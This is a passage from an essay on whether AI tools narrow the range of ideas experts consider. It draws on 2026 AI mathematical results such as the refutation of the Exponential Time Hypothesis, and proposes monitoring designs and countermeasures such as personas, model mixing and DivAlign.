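Chess offers a weaker parallel. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped online players by how much AI feedback they had used and found that the groups that had used more chose less varied openings (a correlation of −0.59). But players who ask for a lot of feedback probably differ in other ways, such as how seriously they study openings.

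### An assumption that a field had shared

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which a whole research field had built. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some way of setting *n* variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c* greater than zero. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard too. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) refers to hundreds if not thousands of such results.

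Experts had little direct evidence for assumptions of this kind. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had drafted notes two years earlier on why people believed two related conjectures, and published them in November in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The main reason he gave was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which he noted isn't mathematical evidence. Their failures are also weaker evidence if those people had tried similar methods, because the failures would then be correlated.

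OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on 26 October, with an algorithm whose exponent is roughly *n* log log *n* / √log *n*. That grows a little more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic followed a day later with its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes the method as a recursion in which each level squares the number of nodes the algorithm works with and reduces the exponent by a constant factor. Squaring a number only doubles its logarithm, so the savings build up extremely slowly. The refutation therefore gave researchers a new idea but no usable program. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version just tries every setting unless the input has at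 least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Theorists took up the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) at once. Two days after the announcement, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) described follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest running time. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

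The two companies' models found algorithms with similar running times within weeks of each other, after people had missed the idea for 27 years. This adds only weak evidence that models from different companies produce similar ideas because, as Youngblood and colleagues note, human scientists have often made major discoveries independently at nearly the same time.

### Spanning trees, matrices and elliptic curves

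A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three described its main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and their own work as checking, simplifying and clarifying. An algorithm that makes random choices had reached the same speed in the 1990s, so the new result gave researchers a method they lacked but did not overturn anything they believed.

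In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, one of which gave a method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) described the manuscripts the next day. The best earlier exponent was about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true one to be 2. In November OpenAI's AI system proved that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Doubling the size of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 under the old method and 4 if the exponent were 2.

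The October method widened the range of known approaches, while the November proof gives researchers a reason to abandon one, the search for an exponent of 2. If fewer researchers now look for faster methods, the number of active approaches will fall, but the drop will reflect agreement based on evidence.

Recent work on elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory, shows less novelty. The rank of such a curve measures how rich its rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The new curves are discoveries, but the searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so number theorists already knew how to look for them.

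The line between a new idea and an extension of an old one isn't sharp. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that somebody already knew. If ideas that use known mathematics don't count as new, then almost no human mathematician has new ideas either.

### Finding the idea in the proof

A correct proof gives experts few new ideas until they can tell what is new in it, and several have found this difficult. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that the AI's paper explained routine setup at length but introduced the crucial step, a particular way of aligning quantum states, deep in the text without comment. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose own open problem an AI system had solved felt that the proof had "powered through" where most people would have stopped to look for something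 simpler. The website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

People can often find the new idea in an AI proof and explain it to others. In a talk abstract posted by Aaronson (2026), the speaker offers other theorists a mental map of one AI proof and identifies its innovation as a new way of constructing codes, "Hadamard with a noise test". Human proofs can be hard to read too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he checked every step of an important proof but had nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition. He adds that readers who get stuck can now ask an AI for help. That may spread the ideas faster, but if everyone asks the same assistant, they may get the same explanation of what matters in the proof.

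### Why successes are a poor sample

The 2026 results show that AI systems can supply ideas that experts had missed, including some that contradict what most experts believed. There are now many good examples.

These cases don't show how often AI gives experts new ideas. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received in the October release. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, about an earlier release, cites Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Companies publish the proofs but not the failed attempts, so outsiders can't see whether the failures all relied on the same few techniques. Someone who read only the successful proofs would probably overestimate how varied the model's ideas are.

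Mathematics is also a favourable case because a computer can check a proof, however strange it looks. A biologist who receives an equally strange hypothesis has to spend months and money testing it, and may well choose a more familiar one. Some experts expect limits even in mathematics. Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had not imagined AI finding proofs this soon, but he still believes that settling P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem, needs techniques that AI won't find by itself.

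### What a field does after the discovery

The weeks after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis provide a little evidence that a new idea can send researchers in many directions rather than draw them all to the same place. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the algorithms from 3-SAT to a general model of computation in which a machine can guess. The paper on crossover points tried to lower the size at which the method becomes worthwhile, and reported that the method also refutes a second hypothesis. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identified problems that the refutation doesn't seem to extend to, mostly because their solutions have to form a connected whole.

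Other researchers looked for a replacement. Brunner and colleagues revived a hypothesis from 1990 and proved it equivalent to a weaker version of the refuted one. The weaker version rules out algorithms whose exponent is *n* raised to a power below 1, and the new algorithms are much slower than that. *Running-Time Lower Bounds* (2026) instead derives hardness results from an assumption in a different branch of complexity theory. Researchers had themselves narrowed the field by relying heavily on one assumption. They are now exploring several, and in this respect AI seems to have widened the range of ideas they consider.

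Still, papers that respond to a result will all concern it. To find out whether complexity theorists as a whole shifted their work toward the refutation, one would have to compare what they all worked on before and after it, and a few weeks is too short for that. If 30 theorists left 30 different problems to work on this one, the variety of their follow-up papers would hide the loss of work on those problems.

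An experiment by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, which Youngblood and colleagues describe, followed an AI discovery for longer, though not among experts. The researchers placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of people who learned from one another. The agents had found a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 discovered alone. It spread and persisted through four later, all-human generations. But a strategy that spreads also replaces others, so the AI could have increased variety at first and reduced it later.

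Of these cases, only Go has years of data on experts, and their moves in the corners of the board became more alike. One possible reason is that a Go program scores every move, so players can consult it at each decision and adopt the highest-scoring one. A published proof gives everyone a new technique without ranking its possible uses. Experts who ask an assistant both to explain a discovery and to suggest their next project are more like the Go players.

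## How narrowing could be detected and countered

The Go studies could examine decades of play because professional games are recorded move by move. Scientists, lawyers and alignment researchers keep no such record of the ideas they considered and dropped. Anyone who wants to detect narrowing in these fields has to start collecting evidence before a tool spreads and find people who will go without it for a while. The three monitoring designs below are proposals.

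### Science: let some laboratories wait

Suppose a university wants to give 80 laboratories a new AI research assistant. If it gives the tool to 20 of them every six months, in random order, the laboratories still waiting are a fair comparison group. Every six months, each laboratory lists the ideas it considered for its next project, including the rejected ones. People who don't know which laboratories have the tool sort the ideas into categories. The university then compares the effective number of ideas and the rate of duplicates between laboratories with and without the tool.

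Samples of ideas have to be the same size when their diversity is compared. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* found that AI-generated research directions grew more alike as the group receiving them grew from 20 to 95 people. The paper also uses a good measure of duplicates, the average similarity between each idea and its closest neighbour, which can reveal even a few near-copies.

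Sorting ideas by hand is slow, but relying on embeddings alone to measure their diversity would be risky. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity score of only 0.37 because they were worded differently. An AI model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. The gap in diversity between people and the model looked two to three times as large with one embedding measure as it did when ideas were sorted into categories. A university that used embeddings might therefore report narrowing when its scientists had only started to write alike.

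The design has weaknesses that better measurement won't fix. Scientists in the waiting laboratories probably use ChatGPT already, so the comparison would show only what the new tool adds. They also read the users' papers, so the tool could influence them indirectly. Taking the tool away from some laboratories wouldn't produce a clean comparison group either, because people may keep producing similar ideas after they stop using a model, as Kumar and colleagues warn. Range is a property of a group, so 80 laboratories in one university provide very few data points, and several universities would have to run the same rollout.

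### Law: what both sides find

Lawyers file their briefs in court, so the citations are already on record, but researchers would still need to find out which lawyers used an AI tool. They could then calculate, for each appeal, the Jaccard overlap between the cases that the two sides cite, and compare appeals in which both sides, one side or neither used an AI tool.

Researchers could also measure the share of cited cases that neither side's AI tool found. If the briefs and the opinion cite 40 different cases between them and the tools returned 28 of those, the share is 30%. Unlike citation stickiness, this share measures how much of the law in a dispute came from outside the tools. Law firms are unlikely to hand over their search logs, so researchers would have to put the legal question to the same products themselves, using several wordings.

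Neither number measures variety across disputes. Measuring that requires counting how many different cases courts and lawyers cite in all the appeals on one legal issue.

### When overlap rises from 0.20 to 0.35

Suppose 100 lawyers research the same problem and each lists 27 cases. Before they adopt an AI tool, two lists have on average 9 of their 45 distinct cases in common, an overlap of 0.20. A year after adoption, they have 14 of 40 in common, an overlap of 0.35. The rise could mean that the tool narrowed the lawyers' research, or that it helped them find better cases.

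Suppose experts identify 15 cases that every good list should include, and the average list used to have 8 of them but now has 13. Even if lawyers pick independently, two lists will now share about 11 of these cases instead of about 4. That alone raises the overlap to about 0.34, although lawyers choose the rest of their cases from as wide a pool as before. Overlap could also rise if lists still include only 8 of the 15 but everyone draws the rest from a pool half the size.

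| | Before | After, if retrieval improved | After, if the range narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap among lawyers with the tool | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Overlap among lawyers still waiting for it | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Essential cases in the average list, out of 15 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Cases that at least one lawyer lists | about 90 | about 90 | about 50 |
| Rulings reversed over an overlooked precedent | some | fewer | as many or more |

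The control group shows whether the tool caused the rise in overlap. If overlap among the waiting lawyers had also risen, say to 0.30, most of the change would have another cause, such as a new landmark decision. The essential cases measure quality, and experts have to choose them without knowing which lists came from the tool. A real trial would probably produce better lists but a smaller pool of cases. The experts would then have to read the 40 or so cases that nobody lists any more and judge whether they were worth finding.

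Reversals are the weakest of these signs. They take years, most losing parties don't appeal, and an appeal court whose clerks use the same tool may overlook the same precedent. In that case, a falling reversal rate would be falsely reassuring. Having people research a random sample of appeals without AI would be a more reliable check.

### Alignment research: what each finding rests on

An AI company could keep a register of the findings it relies on when deciding to release a model. Each entry would record the kind of method used and which model family proposed the study, ran it, graded the results and reviewed the paper.

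The company should use the register to calculate the entropy of approaches both monthly and over the whole project, since a team that moves together from one method to the next would have low entropy each month but high entropy overall. The register would also show how far the findings depend on one model family. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) uses the entropy formula to count the effective number of models in a population, and the same formula works for findings. If 14 of 20 safety findings rest on one family, four on a second and two on a third, the effective number of families is 2.2. If the first family has a blind spot that affects all its work, six findings remain.

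Dependence on one model family isn't proof of error. To estimate how often it matters, the company could repeat a random sample of the studies with another company's model and with people, and count how often the verdict changes. It could also plant known flaws in some studies and check whether reviewers using different models miss the same ones. That would begin to measure the correlation between errors on actual safety research, a figure missing from the argument of Bowkis and colleagues.

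### Asking for several answers

The easiest countermeasure is to change the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke.

The method comes from a theory of why tuned models repeat themselves. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the more typical answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. Suppose α is the strength of this preference and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its earlier version. Among equally good answers, training then raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results. If α is twice β, a joke that was twice as likely as another becomes eight times as likely. A model asked for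 one joke then nearly always gives the most typical one, but a model asked for a set of jokes with their probabilities gives the most typical set, which contains some variety.

In creative writing, asking a model for a list of responses with their probabilities increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times over a direct request. The basic version of this method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and versions that added reasoning or several rounds avoided most of this loss. Much of the benefit may come from the list rather than the probabilities. On a four-point scale, people in the *Verbalized Sampling* study rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The probabilities made a clearer difference for poems and stories.

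This method broadens what each person considers more than what the group considers. As in the invented field, the group's range grows only if the lists differ or people choose different items from them. The method may also work poorly with assistants that search for documents before answering, as legal products do. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results from simply adding diversity prompts to such systems.

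### Different starting points

Deng and colleagues separate two reasons why a model's ideas are alike, and each needs a different remedy. The first is that every conversation with a model starts from the same pooled knowledge, whereas people start from different places. The second is that models, like people, get stuck on their early ideas, which psychologists call *fixation*.

In their first experiment, 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o conversations each produced ten ideas for fitness products. The researchers classified every idea by health goal, psychological need and type of product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of the three, and the model's covered 89. When the model took on the persona of a creative fitness entrepreneur in each conversation, its ideas covered 164. With ordinary personas drawn at random, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding,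 they covered 208, matching the people's total. Personas of famous innovators probably help less because a model associates them with much the same ideas.

Giving the model an ordinary persona started each conversation from a different point but kept it near that point, so each conversation explored less. Deng and colleagues countered this with a step-by-step prompt that had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be more distinct, and then describe the products. With both personas and the step-by-step prompt, 83 conversations covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people. Following similar steps did not help people.

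The remedy is more important for newer models because their ideas vary less without it. The first ideas from ten ordinary GPT-4o conversations covered 8.7 categories on average, while those from GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2. Ten people covered 14.3. Personas and the step-by-step prompt again raised the newer model's total above the human one. But the experiments were only about product ideas, and Deng and colleagues didn't test whether the extra ideas were good.

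*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compares more methods on one scale, using sets of 100 product ideas for students. The score is the average distance between the ideas' embeddings, so small differences mean little.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best single model | 0.756 |
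| GPT-4o solving problems that people had named | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, in batches of 100 | 0.679 |
| A model told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per conversation | 0.452 |

The bottom row is closest to what happens when a hundred people each ask an assistant one question. Within a batch, the model's earlier ideas are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them, but it has no access to ideas from separate conversations. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept adding the same supposedly bold features, especially scents. Adding random Shakespeare sonnets to the prompt barely helped, so the variation apparently has to be relevant to the task.

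Personas take almost no effort to use. The natural equivalent for experts is to describe their own data, failed experiments and doubts before asking for ideas. Assigned directions helped one team of alignment agents, but different human ideas had no lasting effect in a later study. The variety from different starting points may therefore not last if everyone then reads the same results.

### Different models

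Pooling output from four companies' models raised diversity to a level not significantly different from the human one, but the pool scored only 0.007 higher than the best single model. Pooling mainly protects against choosing a poor model, such as o3-mini, which scored 0.495 in the comparison because it kept proposing desk organisers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested 18 open models on requests with many good answers. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of the distinct ones, as a percentage of the highest possible total. The best single model reached 23.8%. A program trained to pick a model for each question reached 26.3%, and always picking the best model would have reached 33.0%. However, such a program sends everyone who asks the same question to the same model. Assigning people to several models at random would do more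 to widen a profession's range of ideas, though some people would get a slightly worse model. The benefit would be limited because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

Hodel and West tested a longer-term reason to keep several models. AI companies train new models partly on text that older ones wrote, which can gradually strip out rare content. The researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small model, then retrained the copies for ten rounds on their combined output. They scored each group by how well its models predicted real Wikipedia text. The single model, which had all the data, did best only over the first two or three rounds. Over all ten, the group of four did best. Mixing in 10% original text at every round didn't remove the advantage of having several models.

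The drawback was that each of the 16 models had little data at the start and predicted poorly. The models had at most a few hundred million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current ones, and predicting Wikipedia text is very different from proposing hypotheses. The experiment is better evidence about how AI companies should train models than about which assistant a scientist should use.

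### Ideas that nobody else was offered

The most direct countermeasure is a system that tracks what it has suggested to everyone. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* describes one called DivAlign. A Claude Haiku model reads up to 15 of a researcher's papers and writes a profile of the person's past work, tools and open problems. It proposes five directions, then scores each for fit, based on whether the researcher could carry it out, could judge the relevant literature and would learn something. To choose which one to give each person, the system reduces each direction's fit score by 0.2 times its similarity to the closest direction already given to someone else.

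For example, a direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to a colleague's direction scores 0.62. Another with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.65, so the researcher gets the second.

The paper tested DivAlign on the profiles of 95 AI researchers. When the model saw only a biography and a list of titles, the average similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour was 0.704. With full profiles and five candidates each, it fell to 0.663, and the penalty for repetition lowered it further to 0.608 with almost no loss of fit. The process took 285 calls to a cheap model, three per person. Sixteen other AI researchers compared sets of directions without knowing where they came from, and more often preferred DivAlign's for breadth, distinctness and quality.

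The main gap in the evidence is that the 95 researchers never saw their directions. A model scored how well the directions fit them, and if a different model had done the scoring, only 36% of researchers would have received the same direction. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, to generate the directions made them more alike before the penalty was applied. The system also needs a central record of what everyone has received, which rival laboratories may not want to share, and it can't prevent overlap with suggestions from other assistants. Because it relies on past papers, it may keep people close to what they already do.

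### Thinking first

People can also write down their own ideas before they consult AI. *Timing Matters* (2025) compared 60 people who either used a model from the start or first thought alone. Those who used the model from the start produced ideas that overlapped more with the model's (0.899 against 0.648). They also wrote fewer supporting ideas (3.9 against 5.6), though that difference could be chance. The diversity of ideas didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

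Thinking before opening the assistant seems to keep people's ideas further from the model's, but it hasn't yet widened the range of ideas in a trial. It takes some time but has few other drawbacks. It also helps with monitoring, because a dated list of the ideas a scientist had before she opened the assistant is the record that the study of laboratories would need.

### Opponents, funders and people who don't use AI

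Institutions could counter narrowing even if nobody changed a prompt, but the evidence here is much thinner.

Adversarial procedure, in which opposing lawyers and the judge's clerk check one another's research, is the only institutional remedy already in everyday use. It will protect less against narrowing if all three use the same AI tool. One proposal is for courts to have their clerks search with a different product from the lawyers'. Mart's finding that six databases returned largely different cases suggests that the clerks would find something new, but would also have to read many irrelevant results. A similar proposal for science and alignment research is to pay a second team to attack important findings using different models.

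A funding agency could set aside part of its budget for proposals unlike those it recently funded. This would give scientists a reason to resist the pull towards the middle that Qian and colleagues found in AI-assisted proposals. Like Kitcher's lab director, the agency could also get people working on a neglected method. Applicants might ask an assistant to make an ordinary plan sound unusual, so reviewers would have to judge the plan and not the wording, perhaps by rejecting the unsound proposals and drawing lots among the rest. The proposals that lost the draw would form a control group, which the agency could later use to find out whether the funding had led to any good ideas.

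In AI safety, some people have proposed keeping a reserve of researchers who never talk to models. They could notice if their colleagues had drifted towards a model's assessment of its own safety, and they would provide the comparison group that every study of the question lacks. A hundred equally reliable advisers whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth about 3.3 independent opinions. Adding three people who are just as reliable, but whose errors are independent, would raise that to about 6.3 if the decision-maker gave the three nearly half the weight, but only to about 3.5 if all 103 opinions counted equally. A small reserve is therefore worth having only if it has real influence, for example through a separate review before a model is released.

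Nobody has tested such a reserve, and it would be hard to keep its members unexposed to AI because they would still read papers that colleagues wrote with it. If only volunteers joined, they would probably be sceptics from the start, and their disagreement would be hard to interpret. Members would also work more slowly and know less about how current models behave, so they would be better suited to theory and reviewing evidence than to experiments on the models.

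### When variety adds worse ideas

All these remedies can go too far, and raising a model's temperature is the clearest case. When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, the number of combinations rose only from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 much of the output was too garbled to classify. In tests of DivAlign, directions chosen only for their difference from one another fit the researchers less well.

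Assigning researchers to new ideas can be a poor use of their time, even when the ideas are sensible. Suppose ten researchers work in pairs on five approaches, each with a 10% chance of success, and the second person in each pair adds nothing. The chance that at least one approach works is 41%. Moving the second person in each pair to a new approach with a 1% chance of success raises it to 44%. But if a second person raises an approach's chance from 10% to 12%, keeping the pairs together gives 47%, so moving people to new approaches lowers the overall chance of success.

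Considering an idea takes far less time and money than pursuing it, so a field can consider a much wider variety of ideas than it can pursue. If an assistant offers 20 hypotheses instead of 5, a scientist may spend an afternoon reading them, but a funder who requires 20 different projects takes people and money away from the best ones. Prompting assistants with personas, using a mix of models and thinking before consulting an assistant are therefore reasonable precautions even on the present evidence, while quotas for unusual research need a trial.
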